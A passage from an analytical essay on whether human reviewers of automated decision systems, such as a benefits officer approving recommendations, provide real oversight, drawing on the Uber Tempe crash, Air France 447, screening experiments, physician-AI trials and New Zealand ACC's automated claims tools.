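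The driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It described such prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

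In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds this ranking of causes inexplicable. The car had completed the same route 72 times without incident, and he thinks the driver was bound to lose vigilance after that. If so, she behaved as Uber should have expected, and it is strange to treat her as the cause and the company as a contributor. Green also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind.

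Under its rules, the NTSB does not assign blame in its investigations, but others quickly did. Elish notes that soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

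The Uber driver is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a working brake pedal, enough time to use it, and a phone she could have left in her bag. But almost everything else that made the crash likely was outside her control. Uber turned off the automatic brakes, cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and made poor use of its tools for supervising drivers. It is fair to hold her responsible for looking away, but unfair that she was the only person to face a criminal charge. If only the driver is held responsible for a death like this, other companies have less reason to leave the automatic brakes on.

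Fear of punishment might keep operators alert, but it could also lead them to override correct recommendations. Overriding more often would be the easier way for the benefits officer to protect herself. If she overturned one in every 20 correct recommendations to be safe, she would add about ten errors a day, while catching every one of the aid's errors would remove only four.

The operator is not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software, and that the technicians could not have known from the machine that it had malfunctioned. The designers' role is much harder to see when an accident becomes public immediately and an operator is visible on video, as in Tempe.

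A more modest version of the argument still holds. Being accountable for a decision includes explaining it and correcting it, and an officer can do both even if she approved the system's recommendation without reading the claim. If the claimant complains about a refusal, she can open the file, find out why the system recommended it, and reverse it if the reason was bad, provided she has the authority to do so.

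Punishment is different because it should depend on how much control a person had. The official who bought the system and accepted its error rate had more control over the missed errors than the officer did. A department could make that official answerable for the system's decisions as a whole, whether or not officers approve them. Spatola warns that a reviewer may remain responsible on paper while in practice relying too heavily on the machine. The reviewer's signature then makes it harder to find out who actually made the decision.

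### A person who can hear reasons

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were accurate and somebody answered for it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend this objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should themselves be open to judgement and its effects. An officer who refuses a claim could lose her job next year and have to make one herself, and she can know that as she decides. Software can never be in the claimant's position, so on this view the claimant loses something even if it reaches the right answer.

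The claimant may also have something to say that the form didn't ask about. Suppose she missed a deadline because her child was in hospital. The system correctly records that she was late, and she doesn't dispute it. She wants someone to accept that the rule should not apply to her this time. Someone has to judge whether her reason justifies an exception, and reading her records more accurately would not settle that.

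Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people need such a right, because human officials are also biased and inconsistent, and it is often just as hard to find out how they reached a decision. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that meets standards of accuracy, privacy and equal treatment. Huq seems right about a claimant whose income the system has misread, since she wants the correct figure and has little reason to care who supplies it. His proposal does less for the mother who missed the deadline. A department could write an exception for children in hospital, but it couldn't write one for every good excuse in advance.

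Neither side has reason to value the officer who approves everything. She doesn't listen to the claimant or make the decision more accurate. She may make matters worse, because a letter with her name on it implies that somebody considered the case, and a claimant who believes that may not object. It would be more respectful to say that a computer refused the claim and give the phone number of a person who can change the decision.

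That raises the question of whether an appeal is enough, or whether a person has to consider every case from the start. If the point is that someone should hear reasons, an appeal often serves it better, since most of the 200 claimants in a day have no objection to make and the few who do can explain it. An appeal also seems to meet the demand of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, provided that the person who hears it can really reverse the result. (Some legal systems give people a right to this sort of review.)

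In an invented example, the system refuses 2,000 of 10,000 claims, and 100 of those refusals are wrong. Thirty of the 100 wrongly refused claimants appeal, as do 190 of the other 1,900. An officer spends an hour on each appeal, or 220 hours in total, and corrects 24 of the 30 wrong refusals. By comparison, approving all 10,000 recommendations at the department's usual pace takes about 400 hours and, if the review is nominal, corrects none of the wrong refusals.

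Appeals are the better use of the officer's time in this example, but 70 people who were entitled to money never asked for it. They may not have understood the letter, or may have been too ill or too frightened to argue with a government office. A right to object would have done little for any Michigan claimant who never saw the fraud questionnaire. An appeal can also come too late, since a family may lose its home in the weeks before a hearing and winning won't get it back.

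So review on appeal gives people the respect they are owed when they can easily use it and the department can undo the harm. Otherwise, the department should hear from them before a refusal takes effect. An officer could telephone each person the system proposes to refuse and ask whether it has missed anything. The officer would still review every refusal, but this differs from approving decisions on a screen because the claimant supplies information that the system never had.

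Officers who hear appeals can also defer to the system. If an appeals officer begins with the system's summary, and her manager treats each reversal as a mistake by the department, she may uphold nearly every decision. She has to be able to disagree with the system without penalty.

### Somebody who can take over

Systems fail, suppliers go out of business and courts order departments to stop using software. If nobody remembers how to assess a claim by then, the department has no other way to process claims. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they don't use, and Horowitz and colleagues add that people may be unable to take control if they never properly understood the system.

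Air France Flight 447 is the best-known example. In 2009, ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose until the wings stalled and lost lift. Every pilot learns to recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the crew did not recover. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Elish reports that two of the three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, and that some accounts treat their loss of manual skill as a main cause.

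The cockpit's design contributed too. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it resumed whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. So the crash doesn't isolate the effect of the pilots' skill. Elish also says that highly automated flying has made air travel much safer, and an airline that gave up autopilots to keep its pilots in practice would probably kill more people than it saved.

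*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) offers more direct evidence on skill. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others. The researchers compared how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

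| | Examinations without AI | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop is six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the earlier rate. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

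The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline. The researchers did not randomly choose which doctors were exposed to the AI, and they had no comparison centres that went without it over the same six months. The mix of patients may have changed, or the doctors may have been busier. Examinations with the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without it. This could be because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the AI was on or off.

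Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have lost a habit, such as scanning the edges of the screen, and might recover it quickly if the AI were permanently withdrawn. A longer study that followed the same doctors after their centres withdrew the AI could show whether they had lost the skill or only the habit.

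These doctors stayed in the loop throughout, holding the instrument, looking at every image and deciding what to remove. That is far more than the benefits officer does. If their detection suffered anyway, clicking "approve" 200 times a day is unlikely to preserve her ability to assess a claim. An officer hired after the system arrived has no skill to preserve, because she has only ever approved recommendations.

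Even a department that keeps its reviewers would have far too few staff if the decision aid broke down. Deciding a claim properly takes 20 minutes, so an officer can decide about 24 in an eight-hour day. Ten officers who approve 2,000 recommendations a day could decide only about 240 claims themselves. Most claims would have to wait, and the department would need people with enough practice to choose which to take first. Officers keep that practice by deciding some claims from scratch and finding out whether they were right.

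A department has days to take over from a failed system, while the crew of Flight 447 had minutes. When there is time, the fallback argument holds even if nobody is watching as the system fails, because an alarm or a run of complaints can reveal the failure and trained staff can then take over. If there are only minutes, the person must also notice the failure herself, so she needs calibrated trust as much as skill. Sometimes another machine is the better fallback, as Volvo's automatic braking would probably have been in Tempe.

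The argument from unforeseen disasters therefore fails once the reviewer stops questioning the system, and so does the fallback argument where a person must notice the failure and respond immediately. The arguments from responsibility and respect can still hold when she is inattentive, as long as someone has the time and authority to reopen a decision. They give the department good reason to keep employing officers, but not to have them spend their days on approvals.

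## Can operators be brought to question the system again?

A department that wants its officers to start reading claims again can plant errors among the files, audit the officers, add a second reviewer, or hide the recommendation until officers have judged the claim themselves. It can also attach warnings to doubtful cases or make officers decide some claims unaided. Most of these measures make people overrule the system more often, which helps only if most of the extra reversals correct wrong recommendations.

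Psychologists distinguish two changes that can make a person catch more errors. Her sensitivity may improve, so that she can better tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Or her criterion may fall, so that she acts on less suspicion and overturns more recommendations, both right and wrong.

Suppose an officer reviews the system's recommendations on 10,000 claims, 200 of which are wrong. She catches 20 per cent of the errors and overturns 0.1 per cent of the correct recommendations, so she removes 40 errors and adds about 10, leaving about 170. Her manager then persuades her to act on weaker suspicions until she catches half the errors. In the standard model, where her suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong recommendations, she now also overturns about 1.2 per cent of the correct ones. She removes 100 errors but adds about 120, leaving about 220, more than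 the 200 there would be without her. If she had instead become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and caught half the errors while still overturning only 0.1 per cent of the correct recommendations, about 110 errors would remain.

### Planted errors

Catch trials test whether a reviewer is still checking, and they also increase the share of cases that contain an error, which matters because people are bad at finding rare things. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which searchers' miss rates rose from about 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent just because the targets were rarer. The main cause was a change in the searchers' criterion, which made them readier to decide that nothing was there.

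Airports routinely plant errors for their security screeners, who inspect X-ray images of bags for weapons and almost never find one. Threat image projection software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into about 1 to 4 per cent of the images. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message then tells the screener whether she found or missed the projected item. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm when the software has inserted nothing.

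In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report a rare target, perhaps because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Telling the benefits officer after each claim that she was right to approve it could have the same effect.

In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) reports an experiment with 71 professional screeners. Each took an hour-long test twice, once with threats in one-eighth of the images and once with threats in half of them. When threats were common, the screeners found more of them but also raised more false alarms. Buser concludes that the screeners' criterion for reporting a threat had shifted, but not their ability to detect one. This conclusion depends on a correction to the usual measure of sensitivity.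 Without it, screeners would have looked more able when threats were rare. Buser estimated the correction from the same experiment, but earlier studies had arrived at nearly the same value.

The screeners knew in advance how common threats would be, yet their criterion for reporting a threat took about 20 minutes to settle. Telling an officer that the system makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to make her question it again; she has to encounter the mistakes herself. Even the lower threat rate in the experiment, one image in eight, was well above the rate airports use, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

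A direct test of catch trials was also disappointing. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) instead gave each test image to one reader and used the time saved to show readers extra images with planted targets. This raised the share of images containing a target from 4 to 44 per cent. The readers were volunteers aged 19 to 29, looking for simple shapes on a screen. In the more realistic of two experiments, the single readers found more targets than the double readers but raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe saw no convincing gain in sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell images with targets from images without them. They had hoped to run a clinical trial next but advised against it.

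More encouragingly, Chen and Howe cite two studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who examine cervical cells, in which short bursts of frequent targets improved sensitivity as well as lowering the criterion. But the effect fades within a few dozen cases, so a department would have to keep planting errors. Those errors would also have to be similar to the ones it wants officers to catch. In another experiment they cite, people who often saw one tool got better at finding a rarer tool, but seeing water bottles often did not help them find a rare gun. Similarly, a misspelt name planted in a benefits file probably won't make an officer look for outdated income figures.

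Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. About 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8 per cent for items projected into bags and 65 per cent for items projected onto loose objects in a tray. Screeners at that airport detected 88 per cent of projections on average, but some may have been easy to recognise as fakes.

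Even if projection only lowers the criterion, it may suit an airport. A false alarm there leads to a bag search of a few minutes, while a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. When the benefits officer overturns a correct recommendation, she decides the claim wrongly. The department could copy the airport by having her send claims she doubts for a thorough check instead of overturning the recommendation. With the lowered criterion, she would send 220 of the 10,000 claims, of which 100 would have wrong recommendations. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 73 hours, or 44 minutes for each error corrected if the checks are always right.

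Catch trials make the system seem less reliable than it is, but they don't change the tendency to relax around a reliable system. Suppose the department adds four files with planted errors to a day's 200 files, four of which are already wrong. The officer then gets eight wrong files out of 204, so a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time seems to her to be wrong about 4 per cent of the time. She will miss some of the planted errors too, and the department has to stop those before they affect a real claimant.

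### Openly imperfect tools

If people watch an unreliable system more closely, a department could use one and tell operators that it is unreliable. This makes most sense when the tool provides information the operator can't easily get otherwise. For example, a program that estimates a prisoner's chance of reoffending can draw on far more records than a judge could read. If the judge knows the program is often wrong, she can treat its estimate as she would an expert witness's opinion and still decide the question herself.

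The drawback is that the tool saves the operator little work, because she has to consider everything she would have considered without it. It also makes more errors for her to catch. The benefits department's old system let fewer errors through than its more accurate replacement only because officers caught most of the old system's errors. If they had caught less than about 57 per cent of them, the old system would have been the worse choice. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters supports the idea only mildly, because the weaker AI did not clearly lead to better decisions.

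The tool's flaws also have to be obvious. By the end, the AI used by the physicians who classified heart sounds was extremely unreliable, but most of them didn't notice. Flaws rarely stay obvious, because as the supplier fixes the glaring mistakes, those that remain are harder to see. People may then start to rely on the tool without anyone deciding that they should. A tired judge at the end of a long list of hearings would probably be among the first.

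### Audits and second reviewers

People who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to look for evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) and found that participants showed less automation bias when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey warn that the results are not conclusive. The study also suggests that a department should consider what it holds people accountable for, because a manager who counts claims per day is already holding the officer accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

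*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people also adjust their criterion when they are being watched, to avoid mistakes. They presumably try to avoid the mistakes that the observer counts. Under European Union rules, many airports retrain screeners whose detection rate for projected threats falls below a minimum, and let them return only after they pass a test. A screener could stay above the minimum by flagging more bags. An audit of benefits officers should therefore count mistaken reversals as well as missed errors.

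Rewards should also be based on enough cases to measure performance reliably. Buser found that this takes about 100 projected threats per screener, even for minimally acceptable reliability. At four planted errors a day, the department would need 25 working days for each officer, and rewards based on a single week would largely reflect luck.

Adding a second reviewer seems a simpler safeguard, but it may make each reviewer less careful. If two officers each miss half of the system's errors, and their misses are independent, only a quarter of the errors get past both. But people who share a task tend to put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest that something similar happens when a person shares a task with an automated aid, so an officer who can rely on both a colleague and a system may relax for two reasons.

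A second searcher also usually misses the targets that the first one misses, according to Chen and Howe. Two benefits officers who read the same faulty summary will probably both accept the wrong income figure, however hard they try. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues, who tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including having two people search together. The only method that worked was giving people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it increased false alarms.

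That is a reason to give the second officer different evidence. If she telephones the claimant while her colleague reads the file, their misses should overlap less. The overlap isn't a reason to prefer catch trials to double reading, since Chen and Howe found no clear difference in sensitivity between them for the same amount of work.

### Judging before seeing the answer

An officer who decides a claim before seeing the recommendation can compare it with her own answer. Judging heart sounds first did not improve the physicians' performance, but two larger studies in 2026 also varied whether people made their own judgment before seeing the recommendation.

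Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour, with help from a customised version of GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians either to see the AI's analysis first or to write down their own first. In both groups, the AI could show where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

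| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who judged first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

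The average scores in this trial can't show which order helps people catch the AI's mistakes, even though they seem to count against judging first. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored higher than the unaided physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. The AI did make some mistakes, though. After physicians who had judged first saw its analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52.

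In the trial, the physicians' answers also influenced the AI's supposedly independent diagnoses. Physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3 per cent of the time when the AI had. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not reliably prevent this. The AI was partly repeating the physicians' own opinions, and anyone who takes that as confirmation will become more confident without good reason. A department can avoid the problem by running the system on a claim before the officer enters her decision, and hiding the result until she has.

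The second study looked more directly at deference. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI, 2026), an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, summarises this work, led by the department's Orson Xu. Nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21 per cent with these explanations, while physicians' accuracy held steady overall. But physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly if it came with an explanation.

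The two studies are compatible. Deferring more to the AI makes people less likely to override it when it is right, but also less likely to catch its errors. If the AI is usually right, seeing its advice first could therefore raise physicians' average scores while making them worse at catching its errors.

Judging first also takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added about a minute to a ten-minute case (a difference that could be due to chance), but the physicians had to analyse the case either way. The benefits officer otherwise doesn't have to, so forming her own view would raise her time per case from about two minutes to 20. The department would lose most of the time it bought the system to save.

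### Warnings on particular cases

A warning that appears only on doubtful cases should have fewer drawbacks, and it could improve sensitivity by showing the reviewer where to look. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such a warning on 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

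The remedy combined a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test with a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The case ratings and lights were based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. Physicians who saw both the reminder and the case ratings and lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

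This result is promising for such a simple remedy, though the interval includes effects too small to matter. The score combines sound and flawed recommendations, so the improvement could come from catching more errors, accepting more good advice, or both. The trial also tested the reminder and the light together, so it can't separate their effects. The light seems more likely to have helped, because it singled out particular recommendations.

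But the light is also a machine's judgement. Physicians may simply have followed it instead of the recommendation, and over months of use they might stop questioning green cases. They would then miss any error that all three rating models missed. Researchers could test whether people are thinking or just obeying the light by showing green on some wrong recommendations and red on some right ones.

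### Returning the task to the person

Operators can also temporarily take a task back from the automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation like the one in the first complacency experiment, with an automated routine monitoring the engine. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions. Midway through the second, some participants had to monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes before the routine resumed. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly had to take over, and the remaining participants kept the automation throughout.

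Every group missed most of the routine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that did it detected significantly more failures than before. Doing the task may have reminded them what a normal engine looked like, or broken their habit of ignoring it. The researchers followed the improvement only to the end of the third session, so it may not last through a working week.

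The benefits department could have each officer decide claims unaided on one day in ten. An officer would finish about 24 claims that day instead of 200, which would reduce her output over the ten days by about 9 per cent. But she would keep some skill at assessing claims, and the department would get decisions that the system had not influenced. It could compare these with the recommendations hidden from her and investigate every disagreement. The 1996 experiment can't show whether she would read more carefully on the other nine days.

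### One kind of system, two doctrines

All these remedies act on individual reviewers, but an organisation's habits may matter more. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile-defence systems with very similar automatic functions, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can identify a target automatically or leave that to the crew. They can either recommend an attack or launch one unless a person stops it.

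The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training drilled crews in routines at the expense of judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq, killing three people. In some of that year's incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target, so the human review was only nominal.

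In the Navy, by contrast, several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty. The Patriot crews had failed to overturn a wrong output, but operators can also overturn a correct one. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, in effect did so in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels and had warnings of an attack, reported a military aircraft that was descending.

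Training and doctrine probably help explain why Patriot crews confirmed attacks so readily, but not why the system misidentified the aircraft. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found fault with Patriot's displays and software as well as its operating philosophy and protocols. Horowitz and colleagues, writing about automation in nuclear forces, also treat design and interfaces as important, along with training and operator culture.

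A handful of accidents also can't show which service's crews were better at reviewing identifications, because that depends on how many wrong ones each service's crews had caught and how many right ones they had rejected. The Navy training manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it can't establish what that crew had learned. Under its rules, sailors must also assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not give the correct reply, so even crews that distrust their equipment can fire at the wrong aircraft.

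### What a remedy has to show

A remedy justifies keeping the officer as a reviewer only if it raises her catch rate without a matching rise in false overrides, and only if the improvement lasts. The department could test for this by randomly assigning officers to work with or without the remedy. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 20 to 40 per cent by the usual statistical standards, it would need about 80 known errors in each group, or more if catch rates vary widely between officers.

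It would also need about 3,000 correct recommendations in each group to notice a rise in the false-override rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. That is only 15 days of one officer's work, and the department would have to re-decide only the claims that officers overturned. Even such a small rise is worth looking for, because in 10,000 claims it would add about 39 errors, nearly cancelling the 40 that the higher catch rate would remove.

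The department should then repeat the measurement after several months, when the remedy has become routine. If it used catch trials, it should also have someone independently re-decide a sample of ordinary claims, to check whether officers are catching more real errors. If they catch more of the planted errors but no more of the real ones, they have only learned to recognise the plants. Airports run a similar check through covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real weapon or bomb through the checkpoint. Buser used the results of these tests to examine whether projection scores reflect real detection.

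## Can the work be divided so that nobody has to watch a reliable machine?

Every remedy for nominal review keeps the officer watching a system that is nearly always right. The argument for the better-than-human threshold comes with a proposal to spare her that job, in which the department would assign part of the work to the machine alone and the rest to her.

### Splitting a decision into parts

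Under this proposal, a department breaks a large decision into smaller ones. It fully automates the parts on which a system passes the threshold and gives people the other parts as whole tasks. In the benefits office, software might confirm each claimant's age and address while the officer works out irregular earnings from payslips and a phone call. She would not approve the age check or be able to change it, and might not see it. Border control works roughly like this where automatic gates check passports and officers handle customs and drug searches.

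Giving people something else to do isn't enough. An officer absorbed in payslips will neglect the age check, much as participants in the first complacency experiment neglected the engine gauges while they flew. The proposal therefore automates only the parts that can safely go unwatched, as a car's automatic gearbox can, and leaves a part to a person if no system is good enough to do it.

Dividing a decision into smaller parts makes it easier to find ones that a machine does almost perfectly, but the errors add up. If software handles four parts of each claim and gets each wrong once in 1,000 times, about four claims in 1,000 will contain an error. The parts also depend on one another, so if the software matches a claim to the wrong person's records, the officer may carefully assess the earnings of someone who never applied.

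### A system that can accept but not decline

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidents, whoever was at fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 per cent of them. Staff used to process every claim by hand, but since September 2018 each one has gone through three automatic checkpoints.

1. The first checks that the claim is complete, with details such as the date and place of the accident, the type of injury and the claimant's residency. Staff deal with incomplete claims.
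2. The second sorts the written description of the accident into categories such as "fall" or "rugby accident", and staff fill in what it can't. ACC uses the categories for statistics and injury prevention. According to a technical summary by ACC (2018), they play no part in deciding whether to accept the claim.
3. The third decides whether to accept the claim at once or refer it to a member of staff.

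The third step uses two statistical models. The first estimates the probability that ACC should accept the claim, mostly from the diagnosis, but also from the delay before the claim, where the accident happened, the claimant's age, how often ACC has accepted claims from the same clinic or doctor, and certain words in the description. If the probability is above a threshold that ACC sets, the system accepts the claim. If it is just below, the second model estimates how complex and costly the claim will be, and the system accepts the simple ones because they cost too little to justify a closer look. Claims well below the threshold go to staff, however simple they are.

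The designers also made the system refer claims to staff when it had little basis for judging them. If fewer than 30 past claims had a particular diagnosis, the model gives that diagnosis such a low weight that a person always decides. A claim with several diagnoses goes to staff if any one of them falls below the threshold, so a claimant with a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning gets a human decision on both.

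The system cannot decline a claim, which makes the stakes much lower. The worst it can do to a claimant at this stage is make them wait, whereas an automated refusal could leave an injured person without an income. Even a system that accepted every claim would be wrong only about 4 per cent of the time, the rate at which ACC now declines claims, and each error would give somebody help they weren't entitled to. Michigan's fraud software was far less accurate than this, although it needed to be far more accurate to be acceptable.

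The drawback is that the system wrongly accepts some claims. These errors cost the scheme's funders money, and the people who receive it have no reason to complain. Wrong acceptances can also hurt claimants, because ACC may revisit its decision later and withdraw help that someone has come to depend on. Claimants whose cases go to staff are not fully protected either, because an officer who knows that the system would not accept a claim may take the referral as a hint to refuse it.

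It is also hard to show that the system is better than ACC's staff. ACC's *How we assess claims* describes the score as the probability that a person assessing the claim would accept it. A model trained to predict people's decisions will also copy their mistakes, and its agreement with staff can't show that it outperforms them. ACC reduced this problem by training the model on the latest decision in each case, which often reflected information that arrived after the first decision. Shortly before the system started, the lawyer Warren Forster argued that ACC had built it on inaccurate data (Otago Daily Times, *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*).

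### What happened to the threshold

In its first week, ACC's automatic claims system accepted 60 per cent of 33,000 claims, according to RNZ's *ACC jobs could be at risk with new automatic system* (2018). Internal reviews released by ACC (2022) report that the system processed 1.18 million claims from lodgement to acceptance in its first year. ACC approved 65 per cent of simple claims within an hour, up from less than 20 per cent.

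ACC first set the threshold so that the system would accept 70 per cent of the claims it was allowed to judge. The remaining claims put so much pressure on staff that ACC lowered the threshold within weeks, and by early 2019 the system was accepting 90 per cent. During the 2020 lockdown ACC raised the target to 95 per cent because it was worried about staffing. It later lowered the target to 93 per cent, then raised it back to 95.

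ACC had some evidence that its decisions were accurate when it made the first of these changes, but a shortage of staff is no reason to think that a claim needs less scrutiny. Tests from before the launch give some idea of the downside of a lower threshold, since they show how many diagnoses the model would have accepted but ACC later declined.

| Share accepted automatically | Later declined | Later declined among the last tenth added |
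|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 0.15% | 0.35% |
| 90% | 0.35% | 1.5% |

At 90 per cent, the overall reversal rate still looks tiny, but the rate for the last tenth added is nearly 100 times that for the first. ACC attributes most of these reversals to information that arrived later, so the model's own error rate is lower. Even so, an average over all automated cases is a poor guide to whether to automate a few more. ACC's 2020 review advised against lowering the probability threshold any further.

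### A second tool, for suspending payments

ACC has since introduced a tool with the opposite purpose. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes HICO, which uses a language model to read medical notes and transcripts of conversations with claimants, and identifies claims where staff might be able to suspend weekly compensation. After a trial that began in October 2025, ACC put HICO into full use in June 2026 for minor injuries such as sprains. A case manager reviews each flagged claim and may send it to a clinical advisor. ACC points out that people still make every decision, but an injured person can lose their income if nobody questions a wrong flag.

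An early version of ACC's tool flagged about 80 per cent of claims for possible suspension, and staff found many of the flags were false. ACC settled on a version that flagged about half. In the trial, clinical advisors recommended suspension in 23.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 15 per cent when staff reviewed claims without the tool. The tool may be better at finding people who no longer qualify, or the advisors may be deferring to it. ACC also told staff who referred a claim to explain why they thought the claimant's incapacity was not related to the injury, which encourages them to agree with the tool. ACC could test whether advisors are deferring by having them assess flagged and unflagged claims without knowing which were which.

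ACC's staff don't approve every flag. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that about half of some 2,100 flagged claims led to no change. The others led to an increase, a suspension or some other adjustment, but ACC's deputy chief executive could not say how many led to each. The tool can't have caused most of the recent rise in suspension letters, from about 26,000 in 2024 to 54,000 in 2025, because its trial started only in October 2025. ACC says it now sends such letters for more reasons, including expired medical certificates.

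### Routing by confidence

ACC's acceptance system mostly assigns whole claims to either the machine or people. The machine handles claims for which its confidence is high, and people handle the rest. In a more refined version, which computer scientists call learning to defer, the system also learns which cases people are likely to get right.

Let q again be the chance that the system is wrong on a particular case, and h the chance that the officer would decide it correctly. Her chance of error is then 1 − h. With k the cost of her time and L the harm from an error, the department should refer the case to her if

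q − (1 − h) > k/L

If the system has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the officer a 15 per cent chance, the system should keep the case even though its confidence is low. If her chance of error is only 4 per cent, referral removes six errors in every 100 such cases. Each referral takes her 20 minutes, so removing one error takes about five and a half hours. Referral is worthwhile if an error does more harm than the loss of that time. A plain confidence threshold leaves out h, the officer's chance of error, so using one means assuming that people do better than the system wherever its confidence is low.

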